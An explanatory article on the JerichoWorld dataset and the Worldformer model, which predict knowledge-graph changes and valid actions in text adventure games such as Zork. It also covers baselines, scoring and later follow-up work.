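# Prithviraj Ammanabrolu's work on world models of text environments and the JerichoWorld dataset

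## Text games, world models and the JerichoWorld dataset

JerichoWorld is a dataset for training programs to predict what a typed command will change in a text adventure game and which commands would change anything. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and Mark Riedl built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Ammanabrolu was Riedl's doctoral student, and presented the work in two papers at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. *Modeling Worlds in Text* describes the dataset, and *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* introduces the Worldformer, a model trained on it. Ammanabrolu moved to UC San Diego in 2024 and runs a lab there that builds world models to guide AI agents, according to the university's *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE* (2024).

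### Playing a game in text

In a text game, the player reads descriptions of a world and types commands in ordinary language. The standard example is *Zork*, from the late 1970s. The player begins in a field west of a white house, next to a small mailbox. Typing "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet, "read leaflet" prints a welcome to the game, and "go north" takes the player to the north side of the house, where the windows are boarded up and a path leads into the trees. In the excerpt that Jansen (2021) prints in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, the player goes into the forest, climbs a tree, takes a jewelled egg from a nest, walks to a clearing and finds a locked grating under a pile of leaves.

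Jansen's survey also explains why researchers use such games. A text world costs much less to build than a 3D one, it can offer dozens of verbs where a 3D simulator typically offers a few simplified actions, and the program doesn't have to recognise objects in images. These features suit research on language agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by reading text and acting through text.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change if an agent takes a given action. Ammanabrolu and Riedl chose to express this prediction as a knowledge graph, a set of triples (subject, relation, object) that records the state of a world. If the player is standing in a kitchen holding a sword, the graph contains (you, in, Kitchen) and (you, have, sword). They also wanted the model to predict the valid actions, which are the commands guaranteed to change the game's current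 state. "Climb tree" is a legal command in a room without a tree, but it isn't valid there because the game only prints that nothing happens. This definition of valid actions comes from Jericho, a software framework that connects learning programs to text games written for people. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced Jericho in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019).

Ammanabrolu and Riedl start from two difficulties that these games pose for a program. One is partial observability. The game describes only the player's current surroundings, while the whole world may hold hundreds of locations, characters and objects. A key in one place may open a chest elsewhere on the map, and the program has to connect picking up the key with unlocking the chest despite the unrelated moves in between. Human players cope by drawing maps, which takes some care because a command like "step into portal"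 can move the player somewhere that no compass direction leads. Hausknecht and colleagues call this mapping problem Textual-SLAM, after simultaneous localization and mapping, the robotics task of charting an unfamiliar place while working out one's own position in it.

The other difficulty is the number of possible commands. *Zork* recognises 697 words and accepts commands of up to five of them, which gives 697^5, or about 1.64 × 10^14, possible commands at every step, nearly all of them gibberish. For four-word commands over 700 words, Hausknecht and colleagues put the total at 240 billion, of which perhaps 100 million would be grammatical and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the game. The average *Zork* state in JerichoWorld has 13 valid actions, so, ignoring synonyms, a program typing random five-word strings would need about ten trillion tries to hit one. *Dual-Scale World Models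 for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) still introduces Jericho with the same two difficulties and the same *Zork* arithmetic.

### From walkthroughs to graphs

To generate the data, Ammanabrolu and Riedl wrote a simple agent that plays each game from a walkthrough, a step-by-step solution of the kind players post online. Because a walkthrough shows only one route to the maximum score, the agent stops along the way, takes a number of random valid actions, then resets to the walkthrough and continues. Each move yields one example, a tuple ⟨s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}⟩ of the state before the move, the action, the state after it and the reward.

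The text in each state is what the game prints, but the graph has to be extracted from the game's internal data. Text games of this kind store their world as an object tree, in which every object has a parent. For example, the mailbox's parent is the field, and the leaflet's parent is the mailbox. The player is also an object, whose parent is the current location and whose children are the carried items. The extraction program walks this tree and writes each link as a triple, with "in" for location and "have" for possession. Objects also have attributes, which are on/off flags such as whether a container is open, and the program writes these as triples with the relation "is".

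Ammanabrolu and Riedl recovered the attributes by decompiling the games, a method they took from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020). For that earlier project, Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues had also combined walkthroughs with random exploration, collecting 221,453 training questions and answers about text games. The questions covered objects and their attributes, but not the full graph of a state or its valid actions, both of which JerichoWorld supplies.

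Jericho finds valid actions by trial. It saves the game, fills a template such as "put _ in _" with the objects at hand, runs the resulting command, checks whether the object tree has changed, and restores the saved game before trying the next command. Templates greatly reduce the search. *Zork* has 237 of them with at most two blanks each, which makes about 115 million combinations over the whole vocabulary, and far fewer when only nearby objects can fill the blanks. The procedure misses actions that change only the game's global variables and not the tree, though Hausknecht and colleagues describe such changes as rare. It also misses commands involving any object that the program fails to identify, so *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its Jericho action lists exact only "up to the objects considered".

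### One record, field by field

The dataset paper includes a full state from *ztuu*, a later game in the *Zork* series. The location field describes the Cultural Complex, a grotesquely decorated anteroom with a hallway to the north, a theatre to the east and a science hall to the south. The room contains a small sign and a pair of razor-like gloves. The previous action is "put on gloves", and the observation field holds the game's confirmation that the player has put them on. The inventory field lists a brass lantern, a pair of glasses, four candy bars and a cheap sword, but not the gloves, which the location field still places in the room. Both fields therefore seem to describe the game just before the action.

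The objects come next, separated into those the player carries and those nearby, each with the text the game prints when the player examines it. Most of this text is descriptive, such as the sign's advertisement for tonight's show, but the entry for "candy" is only the game's request to specify which of the four bars the player means. The attributes are odder, with the sword, the lantern, the sign and the tunnel all marked "animate". Each game's developer defined the attributes for the game's own purposes, so their names don't always have their usual English meanings. Some games have no readable attribute names, so the field is blank.

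The graph for this state has twenty triples. Four place things in the Cultural Complex, including (you, in, Cultural Complex). Eight list possessions, including the gloves, and eight give attributes, such as (glasses, is, clothing). There are eighteen valid actions. Four are compass moves, and most of the others drop, throw or take off something the player has. "Put multi in glasses", which puts a candy bar in the glasses, is valid because it changes the state. Reading the sign isn't on the list because it doesn't change the state, though a human player would surely do it.

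The target graph can also contain facts that the player cannot see yet. In a record from the game *reverb*, the player stands at a pizza parlour's counter in front of a closed box. The graph already places a pizza in the box and a metal file in the pizza. Ammanabrolu and Riedl mark triples that a program could not extract directly from the text, and they consider the hidden ones a strength of the data because a model trained on them might learn to guess what a closed container holds.

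Other gaps look accidental. In the printed state from the game *905*, the player is in bed, with a telephone, a wallet and keys on the end table. "Take phone" and "take keys" are valid actions, yet the graph has only three triples and none mentions the phone or the keys, probably because the player's location in the object tree is the bed, not the room. "Ground truth" here means whatever the traversal of the tree returned. The paper includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, but Ammanabrolu and Riedl left its question on errors and noise unanswered.

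### Size and split

The dataset draws on 36 games, including fantasy, horror, murder mystery and a simulation of getting ready for work. Ammanabrolu and Riedl split it by game, so a model has to make its predictions zero-shot, on games absent from the training data.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 27 | 9 |
| Examples | 24,198 | 7,836 |
| Text per state (tokens) | 133.30 | 118.92 |
| Triples per state | 9.74 | 8.71 |
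| Valid actions per state | 17.41 | 10.30 |

The games vary widely around these averages. In the training set, *acorncourt*, a game about collecting objects, has 36 triples per state, and *enchanter*, where the player learns and casts spells, has 45 valid actions per state. Among the test games, valid actions range from fewer than 4 per state in *pentari* to 18 in *ztuu*. The test games are also less unfamiliar than "zero-shot" might suggest, because the training set includes *zork2* and *zork3*, which belong to the same series as the test games *zork1* and *ztuu*. Together, the games have 17 relations, 6,985 names of things and places, and 11,056 words that can appear in commands.

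### Two prediction tasks and their scores

In graph prediction, the model receives the text and knowledge graph of the current state, together with an action, and predicts the graph of the next state. In valid action prediction, it predicts the list of valid actions for a state, but the two papers give it different inputs. In the dataset paper, the model receives the text and graph of that same state. In the Worldformer paper, it receives only the previous state and the action taken, so it has to work out the result of that action and which actions will then be valid. Only the later version fits the idea of a world model, because an agent could use it before taking an action.

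Both tasks are scored by exact match (EM) and F1. EM measures the overlap between predicted and true items, counting an item only if every part of it is right. Ammanabrolu and Riedl explain that an EM of 20 on valid actions means the model got 20 out of 100 true actions exactly right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true items that the model predicted), so it also penalises wrong extra guesses.

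For graphs they compute each score twice, once over whole triples and once over single tokens, meaning the individual names and relations inside the triples. An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose the player walks into a kitchen with a sword in hand and a lamp on the floor, and the model mixes up the two objects:

| True graph | Predicted graph |
|---|---|
| (you, in, Kitchen) | (you, in, Kitchen) |
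| (lamp, in, Kitchen) | (sword, in, Kitchen) |
| (you, have, sword) | (you, have, lamp) |

One of the three predicted triples is right, so triple-level EM and F1 are both 33. The token-level score is perfect because both columns contain the same words. If the model also adds a false fourth triple, (table, in, Kitchen), triple-level EM stays at 33, but precision falls to one in four and F1 to 29. The triple-level score is more useful for an agent that needs to know whether it is carrying the lamp.

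Valid actions are scored only on whole-item matches, because Ammanabrolu and Riedl reason that a command must match the true one exactly for the game to execute it. That is too strict, since games usually accept several phrasings of the same command. The *ztuu* record lists "put lantern down", and a model that answered "drop lantern" would get no credit even if the game treats the two alike. The scores therefore probably understate how many workable commands a model finds, though it is hard to say by how much. The overall figures in both papers are averages weighted by the number of examples, so a single game, *ludicorp*, gets 28 percent of the weight.

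### What the construction leaves out

The examples cluster around the walkthroughs by design. The random detours go some way off the winning route, but they are unlikely to reach a state in which a player has wandered for two hundred moves or thrown away an item needed for the ending. The detours also use only valid actions, so the data must contain few failed commands, which gives a model little training in predicting that nothing will happen. Later work has kept this method and tried to broaden it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, collected Jericho games by replaying walkthroughs, by walking at random, and by following walkthroughs with a 30 percent chance of a random action at each step. They also cut some walkthroughs short to cover failures.

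The graphs are also local. In every record that the dataset paper prints, the triples describe the player's current surroundings and possessions. They don't include the key left behind three rooms ago, so an agent would have to keep track of such facts some other way. Remembering them was part of the motivation for giving agents a structured memory.

Dependence on the game engine is a harder limit. The graphs and action lists exist because Jericho can read the game's memory, try a command and undo it. This works only for supported games; a program can play others through Jericho, but Jericho can't detect changes in their worlds. A website or an office has no object tree to read, and many actions there can't be undone. Wang and colleagues trained without reference states, on Jericho and two other environments. They had a large language model, GPT-5.2, write descriptions of the state, and kept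 only those from which it then predicted the game's later text well enough.

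## Predicting how the knowledge graph changes

A program can build a knowledge graph of a text game by copying facts from the game's text, but it will miss whatever the text leaves out. Ammanabrolu and Riedl give the example of a player who reads, "You see a locked chest in front of you in the cellar." The true graph has four triples: (you, in, Cellar), (chest, in, Cellar), (chest, is, lockable) and (sword, in, chest). The sentence supports all but the last, because the text won't mention the sword until the player opens the chest. A program trained on such graphs might still guess that the sword is there, and Ammanabrolu and Riedl hoped that these guesses would lead an agent to open chests like this one.

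### The baselines

They compared the Worldformer with four other systems. The rules baseline runs OpenIE, a general tool that extracts subject-relation-object statements from English sentences, and adds hand-written rules for text games, such as recording that the player "has" everything in the inventory. Because it was not trained on game data, it made errors. For example, from a description of a castle hall whose large tapestries are "horribly faded from age", it produced (many large tapestries, is, age).

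The question-answering baseline is Q*BERT, the game-playing agent from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*. It gives a language model a fixed set of questions, such as "What is my current location?" and "What am I carrying?", and the model selects a span of the game's text as the answer to each. A few hand-written rules turn the answers into triples. The model was trained on a general reading-comprehension dataset, the earlier questions about text games, and JerichoWorld records rewritten as questions and answers.

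Seq2Seq (sequence-to-sequence) writes out the next graph instead of highlighting text. An encoder converts the input into vectors, and a decoder then produces the graph one token at a time, choosing each from about 7,000 names and relations. This lets it name a sword that the text hasn't mentioned, but makes the task much harder. Ammanabrolu and Riedl suggested that such models would need constraints based on the structure of graphs, such as the rule that a set can't contain the same triple twice.

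GATA-World adapts an agent built for computer-generated cooking games in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The original agent stores its beliefs as a grid of numbers between −1 and 1, which it updates after every observation. Each number gives the strength of one relation between two of 99 entities. GATA-World instead writes edit commands, each consisting of "add" or "del" and a triple. *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games* (Zelinka, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) had already used such commands, also on cooking games.

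### Predicting only the difference

Most of a graph survives from one move to the next. In the test games, the next graph has 8.71 triples on average, of which only 3.42 are new. The Worldformer therefore predicts the graph difference, meaning the triples that one action adds and removes:

added = G_{t+1} − G_t

removed = G_t − G_{t+1}

Here G_t is the graph before the action and G_{t+1} is the graph after it. Deleting the removed triples from G_t and inserting the added ones gives G_{t+1}.

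GATA-World has to predict both parts, which takes about five commands, or 20 tokens, per move. Ammanabrolu and Riedl halved this to about 10 tokens by having the Worldformer predict only the additions. They worked out the removals from three assumptions about game worlds:

- Locations are fixed relative to one another.
- An object or character can be in only one place at a time.
- An object can't have contradictory attributes, such as open and closed. A program can find such pairs in WordNet, a dictionary database that records opposites.

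In one example from the test game *ludicorp*, the player is in the Meeting Area, where a coil of wire lies on the floor, and is carrying a dragon statue, some plant pots, a ladder and a gun. The graph has seven triples, including (Coil of wire, in, Meeting Area). When the player types "take wire", the only new triple is (you, have, Coil of wire). The program can delete the coil's old triple without a separate prediction, because the coil can't be both on the floor and in the player's hands. The Worldformer predicted the addition correctly, and its printed graph matches the true one in six of seven triples, but the seventh incorrectly places the player inside the dragon statue.

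The method fails when something disappears and nothing replaces it. If a player carrying a sandwich types "eat sandwich", the graph should lose (you, have, sandwich) and gain nothing. With no additions, the method deletes nothing, so the triple stays in the graph. Zelinka and colleagues found a related problem. Preparing a meal in their games uses up several ingredients, but the game's reply mentions only the meal, and all their models did relatively poorly on this action. Inferring deletions from additions wouldn't have helped, because having a meal doesn't contradict having a carrot.

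Duplicate labels are another source of error. *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games* (2023) points out that edit commands based on labels can't represent several objects with the same label. If a player drops one of two identical coins in the cellar, adding the triple (coin, in, Cellar) would delete (you, have, coin), even though the player still has the other coin.

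Some scenery also breaks the assumption that each object is in only one place. The dataset paper shows a graph from the game *deephome* with "ground" and "Kraxis" in the Secret Entrance, while *PLM-based World Models for Text-based Games* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2022) shows another with both on West Royal Road. Deleting the earlier location does little harm if the graph covers only the current room, but it would damage a map that an agent builds up over a whole game. Ammanabrolu and Riedl call their assumptions "generally applicable" and do not say how many exceptions there are.

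### Inside the Worldformer

The Worldformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It has about 380 million parameters, compared with 232 million for Seq2Seq, and consists of two encoders, an aggregator and two decoders.

The text encoder reads the game's text and the current valid actions. Ammanabrolu and Riedl initialized it with the weights of BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary English, then trained it further to fill in hidden words in game text. The graph encoder reads the current triples. They pretrained it similarly, but hid a whole component of a triple at once, such as "Coil of wire", so that it had to recover the complete name.

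The aggregator is a small two-layer network that combines the two encodings into one representation of the state, from which both decoders start. One decoder generates the new triples while attending to the encoded graph, and the other generates the next state's valid actions while attending to the encoded text. Neither decoder was pretrained. At test time, each uses beam search, keeping the 15 most promising partial outputs at each step.

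The Worldformer needs the action as an input because the same room changes differently after "take wire" than after "go east". The task definition lists the action as an input, but the description of the network doesn't say where it enters. It probably joins the text at the encoder, as in the dataset paper's diagram of Seq2Seq.

Training maximises the sum of two log-probabilities:

L_world = log P(G_{t+1} − G_t | S_t, G_t) + log P(V_{t+1} | S_t, O_t)

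S_t is the combined state, O_t is the encoded text and V_{t+1} is the set of valid actions after the move. The first term trains the model to predict the additions to the graph, and the second trains it to predict the valid actions. Both use a Set of Sequences loss, which ignores the order of the triples or actions. Because the decoders share both encoders, training on either task also changes the representation used for the other. Ammanabrolu and Riedl expected this to help because the player's previous action affects where things are, which in turn affects which actions are valid.

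### Scores on unseen games

On the nine test games, the systems scored as follows:

| System | Triple EM | Triple F1 | Token EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4.70 | 7.25 | 13.08 |
| Seq2Seq | 14.29 | 15.54 | 18.80 |
| GATA-World | 24.06 | 25.19 | 35.31 |
| Question answering | 32.79 | 35.48 | 53.58 |
| Worldformer | 39.15 | 41.06 | 51.32 |

The Worldformer's lead on whole triples is statistically significant, but a large part of it comes from one game. On *deephome*, the question-answering system got an EM of 4.42 and the Worldformer got 41.87. Without that game, the overall lead would shrink from 6.4 points to about 3.7. The question-answering system did slightly better on *zork1* (24.56 against 21.62) and on *ludicorp* (41.44 against 40.10), the largest test game.

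The printed *deephome* record may explain why extraction did so badly on that game. Its graph places a tree, a house, a mountain, the ground and Kraxis in the Secret Entrance, but neither the room's description nor the game's reply mentions any of them. The tree, house and mountain are symbols on the door that a player discovers by examining it. If other *deephome* records are similar, an extractive system would have had little relevant text to extract.

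Question answering does about as well as the Worldformer on single tokens, where the difference isn't significant (p = 0.18). Highlighting text is a good way to collect the right words, but Ammanabrolu and Riedl note that it tends to collect too many. At the start of *Zork*, the system gives the player's location as an "open field west of a white house, with a boarded front door", while the graph has "West of House". Its output after "take wire" has the same weakness. It includes every object in the true graph, but only three of its eight triples match exactly. It merges two objects into (you, have, a Long Ladder a Gun) and puts the water cooler in "corner" instead of the Meeting Area.

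Ammanabrolu and Riedl tested the Worldformer's parts by removing them one at a time. Triple EM fell from 39.15 to 29.29 when the model had to predict the whole next graph instead of the difference, to 32.60 without joint training on valid actions, and to 35.94 without the Set of Sequences loss. They attribute the largest drop to the length of the output, since a whole graph takes about 26 tokens. GATA-World's ten-point advantage over Seq2Seq supports this, because GATA-World also predicts differences but has neither joint training nor the Set of Sequences loss. The evidence that the Set of Sequences loss helps is weaker, because removing it lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and scores varied between the three training runs with a standard deviation of up to 3.2.

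It is also unclear what these scores measure. An average next graph has 8.71 triples, of which 5.29 were already in the old graph. A program that copied the old graph would get about 61 percent of the triples right, compared with the Worldformer's 39 percent. Neither paper reports this comparison. The most likely explanation is that the Worldformer's score counts only the added triples, which would mean it found about four in ten of them. That would be a respectable result on unfamiliar games, but the comparison with Seq2Seq, which writes whole graphs, would be rough.

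The printed outputs are whole graphs, and some of their mistakes are in triples that the action didn't change. In the game *temple*, for example, the player puts down a piece of paper, and the Worldformer's output has "bridge" instead of "overhead bridge". A program that edited the true old graph would have kept the full name. The model may have rewritten the whole graph for these examples, or it may have edited a graph that already contained its own earlier mistakes. The outputs don't show which.

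A model's earlier mistakes can greatly affect its later predictions. When Zelinka and colleagues gave their models the true graph before every move, the best reached an F1 of 0.965 on the edit commands. The best F1 for the final graph was 0.697 when each model started from an empty graph and built on its own predictions. The JerichoWorld task supplies the true graph each time and requires predicting only one step, so its scores don't measure how well a model would keep track of a whole game or plan several moves ahead.

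### Which observation the models read

The Worldformer's stated inputs are the chosen action and information from before the move, but one of the printed examples is hard to reconcile with this.

In the game *pentari*, the player stands in an armory with empty weapon racks and a jewelled dagger, then goes east into the Main Hall. The hall's description mentions "several large comfortable couches" and faded tapestries. The Worldformer's predicted graph contains (couch, in, Main Hall) and (faded, in, Main Hall). The old graph already included the Main Hall as a neighbouring room, but neither "couch" nor "faded" appears in the armory's text or graph. Without the hall's description, a model might still predict that a castle hall has a couch. It is much less likely to predict "faded", which isn't an object and looks like a misreading of the sentence about the tapestries.

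The rules baseline's input is easier to determine. Its graph for the same move includes the phrase "Several large comfortable couches" word for word, next to facts about spears in the armory. OpenIE extracts phrases from the text it receives, so that text must have included both rooms. It is normal for the question-answering system to read the later text, since Q*BERT was designed to update its graph after each move. The agents built by Adhikari and colleagues and the models of Zelinka and colleagues also update their graphs after each move.

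Judging from the printed output, the Worldformer probably also received the later text, at least when it produced the *pentari* example. The other evidence is mixed. In the dataset paper's version of the action task, a closely related model had already received the text from after the move. But the Worldformer paper lists the later observation as an input to CALM, one of its baselines for valid actions, and not to the Worldformer. The published settings give the text encoder's maximum input, 1,024 tokens, but don't specify which observation it receives. Kim and colleagues also got a graph score of about 40 from a rebuilt Worldformer whose described inputs stop before the action, though they used a regenerated version of the dataset. A score near 39 may therefore be possible without the later text.

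If the Worldformer needs the text that follows a move, it can serve as a memory by keeping an agent's map up to date. But it can't help the agent choose between "go east" and "take dagger", because the agent would have to make each move to obtain the text. If the Worldformer worked from the earlier text alone, its result is more impressive than the table suggests, since it beat a question-answering system that could read what had happened.

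The claim about the locked chest depends less on the timing. A player who walks into the cellar still can't see the sword, so a model that reads the cellar's description would have to infer that the sword is there. Ammanabrolu and Riedl write that the Worldformer can make an informed guess about a chest's contents, but they report no separate score for hidden facts. They could have measured this ability by scoring the model only on the triples that the dataset marks as missing from the text.

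## Predicting which actions will have an effect

After the player in *ludicorp* picks up the coil of wire, eight commands would change the game's state: three compass moves and five commands for putting down carried objects. The game's text names the objects but never uses the verb "put". Ammanabrolu and Riedl couldn't use the question-answering system for this task because it only highlights words in the text. A model has to supply the verbs itself and match them to suitable objects. For example, "open mailbox" is usually a more reasonable command than "eat mailbox".

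The model also has to get the whole command right, because a slightly wrong command usually wastes a move. For the *ludicorp* state, the Seq2Seq baseline produced "put ladder gun down", which runs two valid commands together. By contrast, a graph with a slightly wrong name for the ladder might still help an agent.

Jericho can already find valid actions by trial, but only in supported games. The search also makes the games much slower to run, according to *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023). *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) says the search is no faster than running GPT-2, a small language model.

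### A loss that ignores the order of actions

A decoder writes its list of actions one word at a time. Ordinarily, each word depends on the input X and on every word before it, so the probability of a list Y with M words is:

P(Y | X) = p(y_1 | X) × p(y_2 | y_1, X) × … × p(y_M | y_1, …, y_{M−1}, X)

Training raises the logarithm of this probability. If the data lists "east, west, take wire", the model learns to write "west" after "east" and "take wire" after both. A model that gave a higher probability to "take wire, east, west" would score poorly in training, even though that answer is equally correct.

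Ten actions can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If the data used a random order each time, even a model that identified all ten actions perfectly could give the listed order a probability of only 1 in 3,628,800. The actual limit is probably higher because the printed lists tend to group similar commands, but the model still has to learn how the lists are ordered.

The Set of Sequences loss treats the actions as independent of one another and chains only the words inside each action. For n actions a_1 to a_n, where action a_j consists of the words w_1, w_2 and so on:

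P(Y | X) = p(a_1 | X) × p(a_2 | X) × … × p(a_n | X)

p(a_j | X) = p(w_1 | X) × p(w_2 | w_1, X) × …

Taking logarithms turns the first product into a sum with one term per action, so the order of the actions doesn't affect the result. The second product keeps the order of words within each action, so the model must still generate "take wire" and not "wire take".

Independence causes a problem when the decoder has to write a list. With ten valid actions, the model maximises the log-probability in the loss function by giving each a probability of one tenth. Ten independent draws from that distribution would include 6.5 different actions on average, and all ten only about once in 2,800 attempts. Always choosing the most likely action could be worse, since the decoder might write "east" ten times. The decoder also couldn't detect when the list was complete, because its decision to stop couldn't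 depend on what it had already written.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl don't explain what prevents this. They say only that the decoders use beam search until they produce an end tag, and the equations alone don't specify a decoder that can write a complete list. The Worldformer's printed lists for *ludicorp* and *temple* contain no exact repeats, though the second includes both "drop vial" and "drop vials", so something must discourage repetition. The decoder may still have access to the earlier actions, as decoders of this type normally do. But if it also used them during training, the actions wouldn't be independent and the loss would be the ordinary one. Alternatively, a rule may remove duplicates, like the one the dataset paper suggests for triples.

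### Scores on unseen games

The Worldformer found more valid actions than either baseline on the nine test games:

| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 13.79 | 19.11 |
| Seq2Seq | 18.10 | 19.44 |
| Worldformer without the Set of Sequences loss | 20.12 | 21.28 |
| Worldformer without joint training | 20.78 | 22.42 |
| Worldformer | 23.22 | 25.54 |

An EM of 23.22 means that the Worldformer correctly predicted between two and three of the ten valid actions in an average state. The new Set of Sequences loss and joint training on graphs each added two to three points. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 1.2, so the evidence for the new loss is firmer here than on the graph task.

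CALM is a version of GPT-2 that Yao and colleagues trained on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that plays text games together online. None of the transcripts came from the Jericho games in their evaluation. The transcripts record the commands that players chose, not all the commands that would have worked, so CALM learned to imitate people rather than list valid actions. Yao and colleagues designed it to give a game-playing agent a short list of promising commands. In their own test, its top 15 suggestions contained about 30 percent of the valid actions at each step of a walkthrough.

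An agent may not need the complete list of valid actions. In *Self-imitation Learning for Action Generation in Text-based Games*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept training CALM on an agent's best playthroughs while the agent played, and removed the model's less likely suggestions. Across six Jericho games, this raised the average score from 19.6 to 31.4 percent of the maximum, compared with 24.9 percent for an agent given Jericho's true list of valid actions. One short game, *snacktime*, accounts for the lead over the agent with the true list. That agent did better on four of the other five games and about equally well on *zork1*.

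CALM got a higher F1 than the Worldformer on two JerichoWorld games, *detective* (34.42 against 25.28) and *pentari* (34.40 against 31.32). Ammanabrolu and Riedl suggest that the ClubFloyd games resemble some test games more than others. However, these CALM scores don't fit the papers' definitions. On *detective*, CALM's EM was 17.37 percent, and a model that finds only that share of the true actions can't have an F1 above 29.6, even if it makes no wrong guesses.

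They explain Seq2Seq's uneven results differently. Its EM was 23.39 on *pentari*, which has fewer than four valid actions per state on average, but only 14.71 on *deephome*, which has about fifteen. They suggest that the model learns moves common to all games, such as "north", before it learns rarer commands. These common moves make up a larger share of a short list of valid actions. In *pentari*'s Main Hall, the valid actions are the four compass moves, so a program that always printed those four would get a perfect score there.

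An even simpler program could copy the current list of valid actions, which the Worldformer receives as input. After "take wire" in *ludicorp*, copying would find seven of the eight valid actions, while the Worldformer found six. In the *temple* example, where the player puts down a piece of paper, copying would find eight of nine. The Worldformer wrote fourteen commands, including "take sky" and "take building", and only "north" was on the true list. Copying works less well when the player enters another room. It would find two of the four valid actions when the player walks into *pentari*'s Main Hall. Neither paper reports a copying baseline, so it is unclear whether the Worldformer's average of 23 percent would beat it.

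### Pretraining and command templates

Kim and colleagues published the main follow-up a year later, rebuilding both the dataset and the model. They generated JerichoWorld 2.0 from the same walkthroughs, with the same number of training examples but 7,505 test examples instead of 7,836. They also wrote out abbreviated commands in full and recorded the template and objects that make up each valid action.

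Their models use BART, a language model whose encoder and decoder both learned from ordinary text by restoring damaged passages. To imitate the original Worldformer, they first erased the pretraining of the action decoder. They then restored it, in a model called Worldformer-BART. Their final model, AWM-BART (for "actionable world model"), fills in command templates:

| Model | Action EM | Action F1 | Graph EM |
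|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained action decoder | 13.44 | 21.69 | 39.95 |
| Worldformer-BART | 25.56 | 37.51 | 40.38 |
| AWM-BART without hard negatives | 29.04 | 42.73 | 41.83 |
| AWM-BART | 40.67 | 55.16 | 41.87 |
| AWM-BART with perfect template choice | 48.94 | 62.63 | 41.87 |

Starting from a pretrained decoder nearly doubled the exact match (EM) score for actions, a much larger gain than the Worldformer got from its new Set of Sequences loss. Kim and colleagues describe training Worldformer-BART with the ordinary left-to-right loss, so good results don't depend on the new loss.

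AWM-BART first scores every template in the game, such as "put _ down", on whether it would produce a valid action in the next state. The decoder then fills in the blanks of each selected template, writing "put gun down" or "put ladder down". Because the decoder handles one template at a time, "take torch" doesn't depend on whether "put gun down" came first. This gives much of the independence that the Set of Sequences loss was meant to provide, but the model won't keep returning to the same template, because it goes through the list only once.

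Choosing templates was the weak point. The first version beat Worldformer-BART by only 3.5 points. Kim and colleagues then used "hard negatives", the templates that this version had wrongly selected, as extra examples of what to reject, and EM rose by another 11.6 points. When they supplied the correct templates instead, EM reached 48.94, so filling in the objects is also difficult.

Graph predictions barely improved, with EM rising from 39.95 to 41.87 across all these changes. Ammanabrolu and Riedl had found that learning to predict graphs and actions together helped both, but here the large improvement in action predictions had little effect on graph predictions.

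### Comparing the 2021 and 2022 scores

The action EM of 40.67 isn't directly comparable with the Worldformer's 23.22, because the test examples differ and the new lists of valid actions are probably longer. Kim and colleagues' error counts and F1 scores together imply about 16 valid actions per state, against 10.30 in the original.

They also seem to have calculated EM differently. For CALM, limited to ten guesses per state, they report an EM of 11.07 and an F1 of 18.98. If EM were the share of valid actions found, that F1 would require about two-thirds of the guesses to be right. Six or seven correct guesses would then be only 11 percent of the valid actions, so a typical state would have about 60. The scores fit much better if EM is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of different actions in the guessed and valid lists combined, which also penalises wrong guesses. With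 that formula, the original Worldformer's F1 of 25.54 corresponds to an EM of about 15, close to the 13.44 of the model with the untrained decoder.

F1 is therefore the safer comparison. CALM's overall F1 is almost the same in both papers, at 19.11 and 18.98, while AWM-BART's 55.16 is more than twice the original Worldformer's score.

But AWM-BART receives each game's template list, an advantage the earlier models lacked. The lists average about 200 templates and never exceed 300. Jericho can extract them from the game, as Hausknecht and colleagues explain, but a first-time player has to discover which commands the game accepts. The test is still zero-shot in the sense that the model never trained on the game, but it no longer has to guess the game's verbs. The small gain before hard negatives suggests that the list alone wasn't enough. Kim and colleagues didn't test Worldformer-BART with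 the same list, so the list's exact contribution is unknown.

### What the models get wrong

Kim and colleagues examined 50 of Worldformer-BART's predictions on validation examples and found three types of error. A single prediction could contain more than one type:

- About 33 percent put an object in the wrong place, for example by trying to put down a first aid kit that the player had not yet picked up.
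- About 48 percent misunderstood what an object can do, as in drinking from an empty bucket or asking a library about a library.
- About 88 percent left out valid actions involving objects that were present.

They wrote a program to count such errors over the whole test set. It caught 91 percent of the errors of the first two types that people had marked in the sample. AWM-BART made 47 percent fewer location errors than Worldformer-BART, 33 percent fewer errors about what objects can do, and 24 percent fewer omissions. Filtering Worldformer-BART's output with COMET, a language model trained on everyday common sense, removed less than 3 percent of the location errors and slightly increased the omissions.

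Omissions remained the most common error. AWM-BART missed about 67,500 valid actions, or nine per state, and made about 17,300 wrong suggestions. Some omissions are surprising because the missed actions were in the input. In one printed *ludicorp* example, the player drops a coil of wire in a copier room. AWM-BART found ten of the twelve valid actions, the same number that copying the previous list of valid actions would have found. It missed "put ladder down" and "put gun down", which were both on that list.

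### Later work

AWM-BART's result appears to be the most recent published score on JerichoWorld's action task. Riedl returned to the problem in another setting with Xie, Yang and colleagues in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024). Their system predicts what must be true before someone can perform a single proposed action, then checks those conditions against a description of the current state. On 200 cooking examples, half of them valid, it correctly judged whether the action was valid 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

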